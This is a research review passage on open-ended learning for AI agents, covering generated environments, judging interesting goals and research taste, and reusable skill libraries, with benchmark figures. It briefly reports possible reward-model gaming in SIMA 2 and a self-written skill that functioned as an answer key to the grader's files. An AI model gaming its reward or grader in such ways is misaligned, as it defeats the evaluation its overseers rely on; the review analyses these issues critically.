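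The success function was less reliable, agreeing with people's judgements 72.7% of the time in a study with 50 participants. Mistakes can accumulate because a task wrongly marked as solved becomes a starting point for others. Language models wrote the task, the reward and the success check, so one misunderstanding could affect all three. The researchers had considered having a model judge images of the robot instead, but such models were not accurate enough in early tests.

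OMNI-EPIC trains a separate network for each task, and Faldor and colleagues offer no evidence that the networks generalise. The system can clearly produce varied tasks, but the experiments don't show whether training on them makes an agent more capable.

### Worlds generated as video

A conventional game engine stores the position of every object and uses rules to calculate what happens next. A video world model instead predicts the next image from earlier images and the player's latest action. Repeating this many times a second produces a world that a person or an agent can move through, without anyone having built that world.

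Google DeepMind (2024) presented Genie 2 as a source of unlimited environments for training and testing agents. It could turn a single image into a three-dimensional world that responded to a keyboard and mouse. Genie 3 followed in 2025, running in real time at 24 frames a second, and users could type in events that changed the world as they explored it. In the NeurIPS keynote abstract *Genie 3*, the model's developers describe an "unlimited curriculum" of simulated environments. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced Genie 4 on 27 October in *Genie 4*. It adds sound and uses Google's Gemini models to help steer the simulation. Some paying subscribers gained access three weeks later (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

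Genie's worlds last up to about two minutes, twice as long as the previous version's, according to gen-ai.news' *Google’s next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026). When DeepMind launched Genie 3, it believed worlds would have to last for hours for Genie to be truly useful, as Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* reports. The lab also didn't recommend Genie 3 as an agent's only training environment.

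The worlds can also change when they shouldn't. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) collects viewers' observations of the launch videos, including a square castle tower that became round and a motorcyclist who acquired a helmet. These are a few anecdotes, but Google acknowledges that objects and details can drift. This may be a nuisance for a film-maker, but it would be worse for an agent learning to remember where it left a key, because the agent could do everything right and still find the key gone. Google also launched the model without a reproducible test of its physics, so it is hard to know how far to trust a collision that looks convincing.

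Practice in a learned world can carry over to a real game. Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) trained inside a learned model of Minecraft and was the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game purely from recorded data. Because the model imitated an existing game, the result is better evidence for learned simulation than for the invention of new environments.

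### SIMA 2

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) tested whether an agent built on a language model could improve by practising in generated worlds. The agent, SIMA 2, is a small version of Gemini that DeepMind trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing video games. It sees the screen and controls a keyboard and mouse, like a human player.

To let SIMA 2 improve without further human demonstrations, the researchers added two more Gemini models. A task setter generates an instruction that the agent can probably carry out in the current scene. A reward model scores a video of the attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. The researchers had adjusted the scoring instructions so that the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. SIMA 2 then trains on its own scored attempts, and the cycle repeats.

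The first tests were in ASKA, a Viking survival game that SIMA 2 hadn't trained on. On a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, it initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter. After several rounds, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. With the task setter choosing what to practise, SIMA 2 also learned to use the game's unfamiliar crafting menu. The researchers then guided it through the game, and within an hour it had built a shelter, getting much further than the original agent.

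For the experiment in generated worlds, the SIMA Team divided Genie 3 environments into city scenes for training and natural scenes for testing. Most tasks involved finding something, such as a lollipop in a sweet shop or a red mushroom. The team doesn't say whether people or a model wrote these tasks. After practice, SIMA 2's scores rose on nearly all the city tasks, often by 25 points or more. It also beat the original agent on most of the tasks in natural scenes, where it had never practised.

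The improvement in unfamiliar scenery suggests that SIMA 2 learned more than the layout of particular streets. But a Gemini-based model scored both the practice and the results, so some of the gain could come from learning what that model rewards. The ASKA shelter is more convincing evidence because it is a milestone in the game itself. But people made ASKA, and Gemini supplied only the practice tasks and rewards. The Genie 3 experiment measured transfer from one group of generated worlds to another, not to games or tests made by people, so it is still unclear how much generated worlds can add to an agent's general ability.

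The task setter took over some of the work of proposing goals and choosing their difficulty. It could identify weak skills and assign more practice on them. The researchers still decided the purpose of that practice by instructing the task setter to focus on skills that help a player advance in ASKA.

### What the generators leave out

The four ways of describing an environment allow increasing variety, but each fixes something before the run begins.

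| Generator | How it specifies an environment | What is fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| POET | Settings for stumps, gaps, stairs and roughness | Types of obstacle, their maximum sizes, the walker's body and the reward |
| Enhanced POET | A network that returns the height of the ground | Motionless ground, the walker's body and the reward |
| OMNI-EPIC | Python code, including the reward | The simulator's physics and the choice of robot |
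| Genie | A text or image prompt, then predicted frames | What the model learned in training and how long a world lasts |

POET limits gaps to 10 units wide and stumps to 5 units tall, so it can eventually reach the maximum difficulty. Enhanced POET can generate endless landscapes, but its network returns only one height for each position, which rules out tunnels, overhangs and moving platforms. In both systems, the task is always to travel from left to right, and the walker can't grow longer legs to cross a wider gap.

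Code has the strongest claim to being unbounded. Faldor and colleagues note that Python can express any computation, so a system that writes its own simulators could in principle create any environment a computer can run. They call this goal Darwin completeness, a term from Clune, and accept that OMNI-EPIC falls short of it because it writes only for PyBullet. Even without that restriction, the argument would show only that Python can express all these environments, not that a language model would write them. A random string generator would also eventually produce every Python program. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no matches for their environments, but they can't rule out that similar ones were in the model's training data. They expect longer runs to keep producing new environments, but a run of 200 iterations can't establish this.

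The SIMA Team goes further, describing Genie as the universal world model that Clune proposed, one that could substitute for any environment. The published training results don't support so broad a claim, since they mainly concern finding things in short-lived scenes. Genie also doesn't check outcomes itself. A game engine can report that a door is locked, but in a Genie world the reward model has to infer this from the image.

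A generator that never ran out of variety still couldn't supply the results of real-world experiments. Suppose the plant-disease researcher wants to know if a new fungicide stops wheat rust. A video model could show the leaves recovering after a spray, and a simulator could calculate the same outcome, but neither would have tested the fungicide. The video would reflect patterns in the model's training data, and the simulator's result would depend on its programmers' assumptions about the fungus. Practice in such a world might still teach an agent how to plan an experiment. Generated environments are more reliable in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check a proof or run the code.

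## Judging which goals are worth pursuing

A generator that can produce endless environments can also give an agent endless pointless goals. Suppose a household robot practising in a simulated kitchen has just learned to lay a fork beside a plate. Its next goal could be to lay the fork a centimetre further left, or to swap it with the knife. If a fork, a knife and a spoon can each lie in any of 100 places, there are 970,200 ways to arrange them. If each new arrangement takes a little practice, a curriculum based on learning progress or on p(1 − p) may keep choosing them, and the robot may never learn a useful skill such as boiling an egg.

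*OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses rearranged silverware to illustrate how small variants of a familiar task can keep yielding small amounts of progress. An agent that generalised perfectly would avoid this trap, because after a few dozen arrangements it would make no further progress on the rest. Real agents generalise imperfectly, so they can fall into it.

Interestingness is the quality of being worth pursuing. Novelty measures how much a task differs from earlier tasks, and difficulty measures how hard it is for the agent now. Neither measures what the task is useful for or what it might lead to, which also affect whether it is worth pursuing. Zhang and colleagues call a task interesting if it is, roughly, worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel. They concede that these words are hard to define and resort to a judge's remark about obscenity, "I know it when I see it".

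Researchers have often tried to write a formula for interest, usually based on novelty or surprise. Zhang and colleagues argue that such formulas fail once a system optimises them. An agent rewarded for novelty, for example, may produce endless solutions that differ only on the surface.

### Stepping stones and deceptive objectives

In their 2015 book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Lehman and Stanley, who introduced novelty search, draw on their experiments to argue that aiming directly at an ambitious goal often makes it harder to reach.

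Their argument depends on stepping stones, intermediate results that later make a different and harder result reachable. Vacuum tubes were a stepping stone to electronic computers, but engineers first developed them for radio. Anyone in 1910 who funded inventions based on how well they did arithmetic would have funded better geared calculators instead of vacuum tubes.

An objective is deceptive when the steps that raise its score lead away from the solution. For example, a maze's exit may be one metre away behind a wall, while the only route to it starts with ten metres in the opposite direction. A search that selects the robots nearest the exit will keep those that stop at the wall. It will discard any that set off the right way, because they finished further from the exit, though novelty search could keep them.

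Picbreeder, a website for breeding pictures, is their best-known example. Each picture came from a small neural network that computed the colour of each point from its position and its distance from the centre. A visitor chose one or more pictures from a set, and the site made a new set from randomly altered copies of their networks. After some generations, the visitor could publish a picture for others to start from. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) traces the ancestry of a published picture of a car, which began as something like a face, then looked like an eye, then a frog. A visitor who wanted a car and always chose the most car-like picture would have had no reason to choose the face.

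Earlier researchers had tested this by using finished Picbreeder pictures as targets and selecting for similarity to them. According to Earle and colleagues, that search fails, although it does better when it also preserves variety. Gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every weight to bring the picture closer to the target, works well if the network's structure is fixed in advance. Whether a target is deceptive can therefore depend on the search method.

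This weakens the argument less than it may seem to, because gradient descent needs the finished picture as a target, and nobody had a picture of the car until a visitor bred it. The two methods may also produce different networks. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* compares three networks that draw a skull. The one bred by people had the cleanest internal organisation, followed by the one bred by AI agents, and the one trained by gradient descent was the most fractured. Three networks are too few to support a general rule.

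### The cost of searching without a goal

Searching for novelty can waste much effort in a large space. In an enclosed maze, a search that keeps finding new places will probably reach the exit, since there are few other places to go. Lehman and Stanley also tried a maze with a gap in its outer wall, which let robots wander off into empty space. Every spot out there was new, so novelty search rarely found the exit. Most large spaces resemble the open maze. A robot in a kitchen, for example, could keep finding new arrangements of the cutlery without learning to do anything useful.

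Lehman and Stanley added a minimal criterion to novelty search. In an open maze, for example, the criterion might reject any robot that ended up outside. In their maze experiments, this version found solutions more consistently than plain novelty search or a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. They also accept that objectives work well for modest goals when the steps are already known. Picbreeder's visitors had no target, but they still chose selectively, rejecting most of what they saw.

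This reply is good, but it relies on someone who can tell what to reject. A rule about staying inside a maze is easy to write, whereas a search in a kitchen or a laboratory needs something closer to the visitor's judgment.

### OMNI

Zhang and colleagues proposed getting that judgement from a language model. People constantly write about what they find fascinating or dull, so a model trained on their writing should have absorbed some of their taste. OMNI combines it with learning progress:

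1. The program estimates learning progress on each task by comparing a faster and a slower running average of the agent's success rate, with changes at low success rates magnified. Tasks with more progress get more weight.
2. A language model reads a description of the environment, some examples of interesting choices and a list of what the agent already does well. It then labels the other tasks interesting or boring.
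3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and samples tasks in proportion to the results.

Suppose an agent makes the same progress on each of 15 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. Labeling the tasks as interesting or boring would reduce the share of practice it spends on boring ones from 86% to 0.6%.

Zhang and colleagues used almost these numbers in the Minecraft-like game Crafter. They treated 15 of the game's own tasks as interesting and added 90 boring variants, such as collecting two, three or ten pieces of wood, and 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed. Their second test used BabyAI, a grid world with 1,364 tasks made from sequences of up to five instructions, such as "go to" and "pick up". They trained ten agents with each method for 100 million steps and counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. The table gives the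 median results.

| Curriculum | Crafter: tasks learned | Crafter: interesting tasks learned, out of 15 | Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | BabyAI: tasks learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks equally | 4 | 3 | 10% | 1 |
| Learning progress | 55 | 9 | 52% | 4 |
| OMNI | 82 | 14 | 78% | 8 |

In Crafter, learning progress accounts for most of the gain in the total, and the language model adds a substantial further gain. OMNI's agents also learned more of the boring tasks, even though they hardly practised them. This makes sense because advanced tasks often require doing simpler ones several times, so an agent learns to collect several pieces of wood while practising harder tasks.

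The labels were nearly as useful as ideal labels the researchers had designed. They also worked when the boring tasks were combinations of interesting ones, or the same tasks under other names, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". But the researchers had decided beforehand which tasks were boring, and the prompt contained examples of good choices. The experiment therefore shows that a language model can apply a distinction most people would find obvious.

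In a third test, GPT-4 invented the tasks itself, for a simulated robot in a realistic kitchen. After the robot had learned to find a potato and a knife, GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato. OMNI's robots learned more tasks than robots trained on randomly generated ones. However, most of the random tasks were too hard, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from OMNI's tasks being more interesting and how much from their being easier. A later system, OMNI-EPIC, filters new tasks by comparing each one with the most similar tasks in its archive. Faldor and colleagues liken this to a researcher checking the literature before publishing.

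A model that learns from existing text which goals are interesting learns what people found interesting in the past. Text about calculation written before 1910 would have given such a model little reason to recommend work on vacuum tubes, which were later used to build electronic computers. If the stepping stones to a great discovery look irrelevant beforehand, a curriculum that drops goals that look boring might drop them.

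One can reply that people also get their taste from the past and still make discoveries. OMNI also uses its model to judge each task against what the agent can already do, so it can assess combinations that nobody has written about. That is probably enough for kitchen skills, where common sense is a good guide to what is worth learning. It may not be enough for research, where progress sometimes depends on people changing their minds about what matters. Experiments in Crafter can't settle the question, because the game's designers already knew which tasks led to further progress.

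### Picbreeder without people

Picbreeder is a harder test of taste, since nobody can list the good pictures in advance. Earle and colleagues rebuilt the site and replaced its visitors with vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. The main experiments used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ten agents worked in parallel on a shared archive, in sessions that ran like this:

1. The agent looks at 100 published pictures, with equal shares of top-rated, best new, most branched, latest and random ones. It continues from one of them or starts afresh.
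2. It sees 15 pictures and chooses one or more as parents of the next 15. It can also switch colour on or off and change the strength of the random alterations.
3. After 20 generations, it publishes one picture with a title.

A separate copy of the model rated pictures from 1 to 5. The agents received no target or definition of progress. At first they could choose when to publish, but they did so almost immediately and left. The researchers therefore fixed the length at 20 generations, slightly below the human average.

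An experiment ran for 2,000 sessions and produced 2,000 pictures, and the researchers repeated each experiment with six random seeds. For comparison, they had 9,758 pictures that people had published between 2008 and about 2016, along with each picture's ancestry.

Four measures compare the archives. Semantic recall is how closely the best match in the archive resembles each of 1,824 everyday objects. Tree balance is higher when new pictures descend from many parts of the family tree instead of a few favourites. Semantic coverage measures the range of subjects. A model writes a caption for each picture, another turns the captions into points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and a program picks 100 representative points by repeatedly adding the one furthest from those already chosen. Coverage is then:

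r = max over captions x of [ min over representatives c of distance(x, c) ]

Coverage is the largest distance from any caption to its nearest representative. Because of how the program picks representatives, a coverage of r means that the archive contains at least 101 captions that are all r or more apart. Visual coverage is the same measure applied to the pictures.

| Who made the choices | Semantic recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
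|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random program | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
| Model, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Model, 25% random actions | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| Model, no memory | 0.082 | 0.527 | 0.632 | 0.305 |
| Model, full memory of the session | 0.083 | 0.595 | 0.697 | 0.350 |
| Model, 10 personas | 0.086 | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Model, 100 personas | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
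| Model, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

On standard settings, the model's pictures resembled real objects more than random pictures did but covered hardly any more subjects. The archives contained dozens of small variations on the same few forms, including a fox and a fishbone, much like the robot's cutlery. The agents kept returning to the same parents. One of their cars descended from an abstract bird through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament, so the agents were already exploring car parts long before they produced a car, whereas the people who bred a car had jumped to it from a frog.

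The researchers replaced some of the model's choices within a session with random ones. Replacing a quarter of them widened the range of subjects without making the pictures less recognisable, but replacing more made the pictures blurrier. The random choices did little to stop the agents from branching from their favourites. Some recognisable forms appeared even when every choice within a session was random and the model only picked starting points and rated results.

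**Memory.** Agents that saw only the current 15 pictures often published duplicates. Agents that also saw one previous step, the standard setting, produced the most recognisable pictures. With ten previous steps, semantic recall fell to 0.079, and several runs filled up with near-photographic pictures of drink cans seen from above. Earle and colleagues suggest that the agents were reinforcing their own earlier decisions. Coverage recovered when agents saw the whole session, but they also had to explain how each published picture was new, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the longer memory from the effect of the extra instruction.

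Another language model wrote up to 1,000 personality descriptions, or personas, and each session began with one drawn at random. With only ten personas, agents tended to keep to their own small areas of the archive. One persona, which was searching for the colour of terracotta, produced many almost identical reddish rectangles. With 1,000 personas, an agent rarely found its own kind of picture among the 100 on offer, so it had to start from another persona's. Semantic coverage rose to 0.734, compared with 0.730 for people, a difference well within the margin of error.

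However, between 10% and 20% of the pictures in these archives were noise-like patterns, mostly in shades of grey, that people can't interpret. Such patterns were almost absent under the other settings. Earle and colleagues think they work like adversarial images, in which a neural network confidently recognises something that no person can see. A pattern that many agents with different tastes have altered may satisfy several of them at once, and a captioning model may describe each such pattern differently.

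The coverage formula makes this a serious problem. An archive of 2,000 pictures would contain 200 to 400 of these patterns, which alone could supply 101 widely separated captions. The score of 0.734 is therefore weak evidence that the agents matched people's range of ideas. Earle and colleagues propose captioning the same pattern several times to see whether the descriptions vary, but they haven't yet done so. The rise in visual coverage doesn't depend on captions, though noise could raise that too. Using 100 personas gave somewhat more encouraging results, improving all four measures over the standard settings.

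The human archive also had advantages unrelated to taste. Probably thousands of people contributed to it, whereas each AI archive came from one model. People could also leave without publishing if they had bred nothing good, an option the agents lacked. The models are now old, although newer ones may not do better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and became more fixated on perfecting particular images. Sakana AI, where several of the researchers work, thinks people are better at recognising when an accident is worth pursuing. The experiment supports that explanation but doesn't separate the effect of this skill from the effect of having a larger and more varied group of contributors.

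### Judging research proposals

Taste matters more when a poor choice wastes months of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from poor ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

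The researchers often disagreed. Before the discussions, one researcher's preference matched another's only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After the discussions, agreement rose to 68%, counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only the pairs of proposals that a confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label for the better proposal in these pairs 77% of the time.

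Anthropic's Fable 5 scored highest of the 19 models, agreeing with 60% of the labels. A model that guessed would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so this result is at the edge of what luck could produce, and luck is more likely to explain the best of 19 scores than a single model's score. But Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when given more time to reason, which suggests some real ability. No other model did clearly better than chance, and the lowest score was about 41%. Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance although they were then among the strongest models on general tests of agents, so greater general ability doesn't reliably bring better scores on this test.

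Some of the errors have little to do with taste. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on pairs written for the same question rose by 17 points, but there were only 18 such pairs. On the 74 pairs written for different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%.

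A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance to form a considered view. The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models apparently couldn't search the web. Another comment suggested letting the models debate, as the researchers had.

If a model agreed with the labels as often as people do, it could probably replace these researchers for quick sorting. That wouldn't show that the proposals it preferred lead to better research, because nobody carried them out. About 23% of the researchers' own disagreements came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, which an experiment could settle. Another 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility, and more evidence of that kind wouldn't resolve those.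 Selecting clear-cut pairs makes the labels more reliable but leaves out many proposals whose value is in dispute, and those may include the stepping stones. The test also doesn't cover choosing a research question, because Baig and colleagues supplied the question for every proposal.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) uses later papers instead of a panel to evaluate proposals. Six models read the research literature available in 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, which the researchers compared with papers published in those fields in 2026. The models chose the same tasks and methods as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. This comparison avoids relying on ten-minute judgements, but it penalises originality because a brilliant proposal that no one else thought of counts as a miss.

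To check for such missed opportunities, experts reviewed AI proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper scored lowest. This suggests that most of those ideas were weak, but the experts were only predicting success, so they would also have given low scores to ideas whose success would have surprised them.

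## Keeping and reusing skills

A language-model agent normally starts each task with the same weights and an empty context, so it has to work out again whatever it worked out in earlier ones. One remedy is a skill library, a store of procedures, usually code or written instructions, that the agent retrieves for later tasks.

### Skills, logs and weights

Suppose an agent measuring rust in photographs of leaves spends an hour discovering that one camera saves the red and blue channels in the wrong order. A log would contain the whole hour, wrong guesses included, and the agent would have to reread it to find the useful part. A skill would be a short file with an instruction, such as "if the leaves look blue, swap the red and blue channels before measuring", and a script that makes the swap. Developers could also change the model's weights by training it on examples until it made the swap without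 a reminder.

*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) distinguishes parametric learning, which changes the model's weights, from non-parametric learning, which changes only the agent's long-term memory, tools or interface. Training a model on new tasks can damage its older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, whereas saving a skill as a file leaves the model unchanged. People can also read and correct a saved skill, and a different model can use it. However, the skill has no effect unless the agent finds it, recognises that it applies and follows it.

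In 2025 Anthropic introduced a common format for skills: a folder with an instruction file and optional scripts and reference documents. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, counted about two million published skills. Of those they could download, 60% were a single file.

### Voyager

An influential early skill library belonged to an agent that played Minecraft. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, connected OpenAI's GPT-4 to the game and left it to choose its own tasks. (Their first author is Guanzhi Wang, not the Rui Wang of POET.) Voyager repeats this cycle:

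1. Propose a task. GPT-4 reads an overall aim, "discovering as many diverse things as possible", along with the agent's inventory, its surroundings and the tasks it has completed or failed. It suggests a next task that shouldn't be too hard.
2. Retrieve skills. The smaller GPT-3.5 drafts a general plan for the task. A program converts the plan and the latest feedback from the game into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents meaning, and fetches the five skills whose descriptions have the most similar embeddings.
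3. Write and run code. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript program, which can call the retrieved skills. It then reads any error messages and the game's feedback, for example that making sticks requires two more planks.
4. Check the result. Another copy of GPT-4 decides from the agent's state whether it has completed the task, and suggests a correction if not. After four unsuccessful rounds, Voyager moves on to another task.
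5. Store the program. If the check succeeds, the program enters the library with a description by GPT-3.5.

In 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, more than three times as many as the other language-model agents. It made wooden, stone and iron tools in all three runs and a diamond tool in one. The other agents were weak baselines because no language-model agent for Minecraft was available at the time, so the researchers adapted ones designed for text.

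They also removed or replaced parts of Voyager to see how much each contributed.

| Change to Voyager | Effect on the discovery of new items |
|---|---|
| Random tasks in place of GPT-4's choices | 93% fewer items |
| GPT-3.5 writes the code | About 82% fewer items |
| No self-check | 73% fewer items |
| No skill library | Discovery levels off later in the run |

The library made the least difference early on. Without it, Voyager reached stone tools sooner, after 9 rounds instead of 11, but took 29 rounds instead of 21 to reach iron tools. Voyager never made a diamond tool without the library, but the full system did so only once, so that difference could be luck.

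Much of Voyager's ability came from GPT-4's pretraining, which included text about Minecraft. GPT-4 had learned roughly which tools are needed to get others. This probably explains much of why the tasks it proposed worked better than random ones, many of which require items the agent doesn't have yet. Its mistakes also suggest outside knowledge, since it sometimes proposed making a copper sword, which doesn't exist in the game. People supplied Mineflayer, a programming interface that handles movement and mining, so GPT-4 never had to interpret the screen or press a key. They also wrote the curriculum prompt, which *VoyagerVision* (2025), a later extension, describes as focused on collecting resources from wood to diamond. Voyager is good evidence that a model can organise its own practice in a world covered by its training data, but weaker evidence that it could do so in an unfamiliar one.

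### ASPIRE

Guanzhi Wang and Linxi Fan, who worked on Voyager, later helped lead ASPIRE, a robot system from NVIDIA. In *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent writes robot programs from ready-made functions for recognising objects, planning movements and gripping. When a program fails, the agent can inspect a record of every function call, including its inputs, its outputs and images from just before and after.

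In one simulated household task, the robot had to pick up a radio from a table. It found the radio but couldn't get near it. The record showed that the vision function had worked but the path planner had failed repeatedly, because the robot's intended position was too close to the table. The agent rewrote the program to try other approach angles, and the robot picked up the radio.

ASPIRE then stored the repair, rather than the whole radio program, as a skill. A skill describes the sign of failure, when the repair applies and what to do, sometimes with a sketch of the code. Before the skill enters the library, a fresh agent has to make it work on the original task. This is a stricter test than Voyager's, in which a copy of GPT-4 judged a single successful run. If ordinary debugging gets stuck, ASPIRE tries several different programs at once and builds on the best ones.

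To test transfer, Lu and colleagues built a library from 90 short simulated tasks and used it on longer tasks that ASPIRE hadn't practised. ASPIRE wrote one program per task, with no debugging or retries. It succeeded in 31% of trials, compared with 4% for CaP-Agent0, an earlier coding agent. The 31% is the average of 23% when the researchers moved the objects and 38% when they changed the instructions.

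Skills from simulation also helped a real two-armed robot with different hardware and a different programming interface. With a relevant skill, the coding agent's program lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials instead of 13, and the agent used about a tenth as many tokens to get its first success. For opening and pushing a drawer, successes rose from 0 to 11 in 20 trials. The researchers picked the skill for each task, so these trials show that the skills were useful but not that the agent could have found the right one itself. People also supplied ASPIRE's programming interface and list of tasks, so it had less freedom than Voyager to set its own goals, although it chose the order in which to practise the tasks.

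### Learning or extra attempts?

An agent can improve over several attempts without learning anything. If it succeeds on 30% of independent attempts, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.3)ᵏ

An agent that succeeds on 30% of single attempts has a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in four independent attempts. If the agent wrote a note after each failure, this rise might look like the result of the notes, even if it never read them. A fair comparison gives an agent without a library the same number of attempts, the same feedback and the same amount of computation. Jiang recommends such budget-matched comparisons and argues that without them nobody can tell whether a gain comes from self-improvement.

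Wang and colleagues tested how much reusing skills helps by putting Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and giving it four unfamiliar tasks, such as making a compass. Each agent had three trials per task and up to 50 rounds of prompting per trial.

| Agent | Successful trials, out of 12 | Average rounds needed, by task |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGPT | 0 | – |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 4 | 30 to 39 |
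| Voyager without its library | 11 | 26 to 36 |
| Voyager | 12 | 18 to 21 |

Voyager succeeded in 12 trials and AutoGPT in none, but the skills Voyager brought from its earlier world explain little of that difference. Without its skill library, Voyager still succeeded in 11 trials by writing code, checking the result and trying again. The library mainly made Voyager faster, reducing the average from about 30 rounds to 19. With a limit of 25 rounds instead of 50, the library would probably have seemed essential. AutoGPT also had 50 rounds but no self-check, so retries evidently help much more when an agent can tell what went wrong.

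ASPIRE's 31% doesn't have this problem, since only CaP-Agent0 could retry during the test. CaP-Agent0 also differs from ASPIRE in other ways, so the best evidence that the library helps is a comparison of ASPIRE with itself. Lu and colleagues tested it with an empty library and with libraries built from 25, 50 and 90 tasks, and success rose with each increase. The comparison doesn't account for the computation needed to build the library, which is worthwhile only if later tasks use the library often enough.

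In another ASPIRE experiment, the researchers built a full library with a newer model and then returned to five tasks with low scores. Success on one of them, putting a bottle in a drawer, rose from 0% to 72%, and the average over all 20 tasks in the set rose from 74.6% to 82.2%. But the agent also did more debugging on those five tasks, and the researchers didn't test the extra debugging without the extra skills, so the library may have caused all of the improvement or very little of it.

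In *ContinualSkillBench*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether maintaining a skill library helps agents more than just keeping a history of past work. Agents worked through sequences of 100 related tasks and received feedback after each one. The researchers tested two models in law, finance and healthcare. Agents that started afresh on every task averaged 0.469 out of 1, those that kept their history and feedback averaged 0.585, and those that also maintained a skill library averaged 0.582.

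On average, then, the history accounted for all of the gain. The library improved scores for exact answers in five of six comparisons and tied in the other, but it lowered scores for open-ended answers in five of six. A written procedure may help an agent get a format exactly right but also keep it using an old approach when the next question needs a new one. A library might matter more over thousands of tasks, when an agent could no longer reread its whole history, but these sequences ended at 100 tasks.

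### Skills written by people and by agents

In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills raised agents' average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5% over 87 tasks and 18 combinations of model and harness. Li and colleagues also tested three of the combinations with skills the agents had written themselves.

| Agent | No skills | Self-written skills | Human-written skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
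| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

All three agents did worse with their own skills than with none. However, one agent wrote the skills under instructions not to solve the task, and a fresh agent then had to use them, so the experiment tested whether a model can write useful advice in advance, not whether it can learn from experience.

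Li and colleagues examined some of the runs with the largest differences. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the agent never opened the new skills, so their content can't have caused those failures. In one Claude Code run, writing the skill used up the time for the task. In another skill, the agent had stated confidently that a three-dimensional scan was in millimetres, and agents that trusted this calculated a mass wrong by a factor of 1,000. The most successful self-written skill was effectively an answer key, because the agent that wrote it had explored the same files the grader would check. The fall of 8 to 12 points is therefore partly a result of the set-up. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports a fall of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, though *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) cautions that the tasks changed between versions.

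Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave self-written skills a more favorable test in *SkillLearnBench*. An agent saw one example of a task, wrote a skill, and in some conditions revised it after trying it out. The researchers then tested the skill on several variants of the task, such as the same financial analysis with different data. The agent solving these variants succeeded 10% of the time without skills and 74.5% of the time with human-written ones. The best self-written skills closed about 45% of that gap, which implies a success rate of about 39%. The gap was large by design, since the researchers chose tasks that the agent usually failed without a skill but could solve with a human-written one.

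Self-written skills can therefore help, but in one comparison, revising them without outside information didn't. Skills written in a single pass led to 30% success, which fell to 26.5% after the agent reviewed its own attempt and revised the skill. An agent that misunderstands a task can misjudge its attempt in the same way, and then write the misunderstanding into the skill. When the agent could instead question a teacher with access to the human-written skill, success rose to 34%, although some of the teacher's knowledge presumably came from that skill. More capable models didn't reliably write better skills.

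### How libraries fail as they grow

A larger library is more likely to contain a useful skill, but it also makes the right skill harder to find. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested this on 84 *SkillsBench* tasks. Agents did best when the researchers told them to load the relevant human-written skills. They did substantially worse when they had to decide which skills to load, and worse again when irrelevant skills were mixed in with the right ones. In the hardest conditions, they had to search a collection of 34,000 skills.

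Even relevant skills can interfere with one another. In *SkillsBench*, human-written skills added 18 to 19 points on tasks with one to three skills, but only 10 points on tasks with four or more. The longest instructions added less than one point, though only five tasks had instructions that long. On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with the human-written skills than without them. Some of those skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simple one would have worked, or a tool that the agent couldn't debug.

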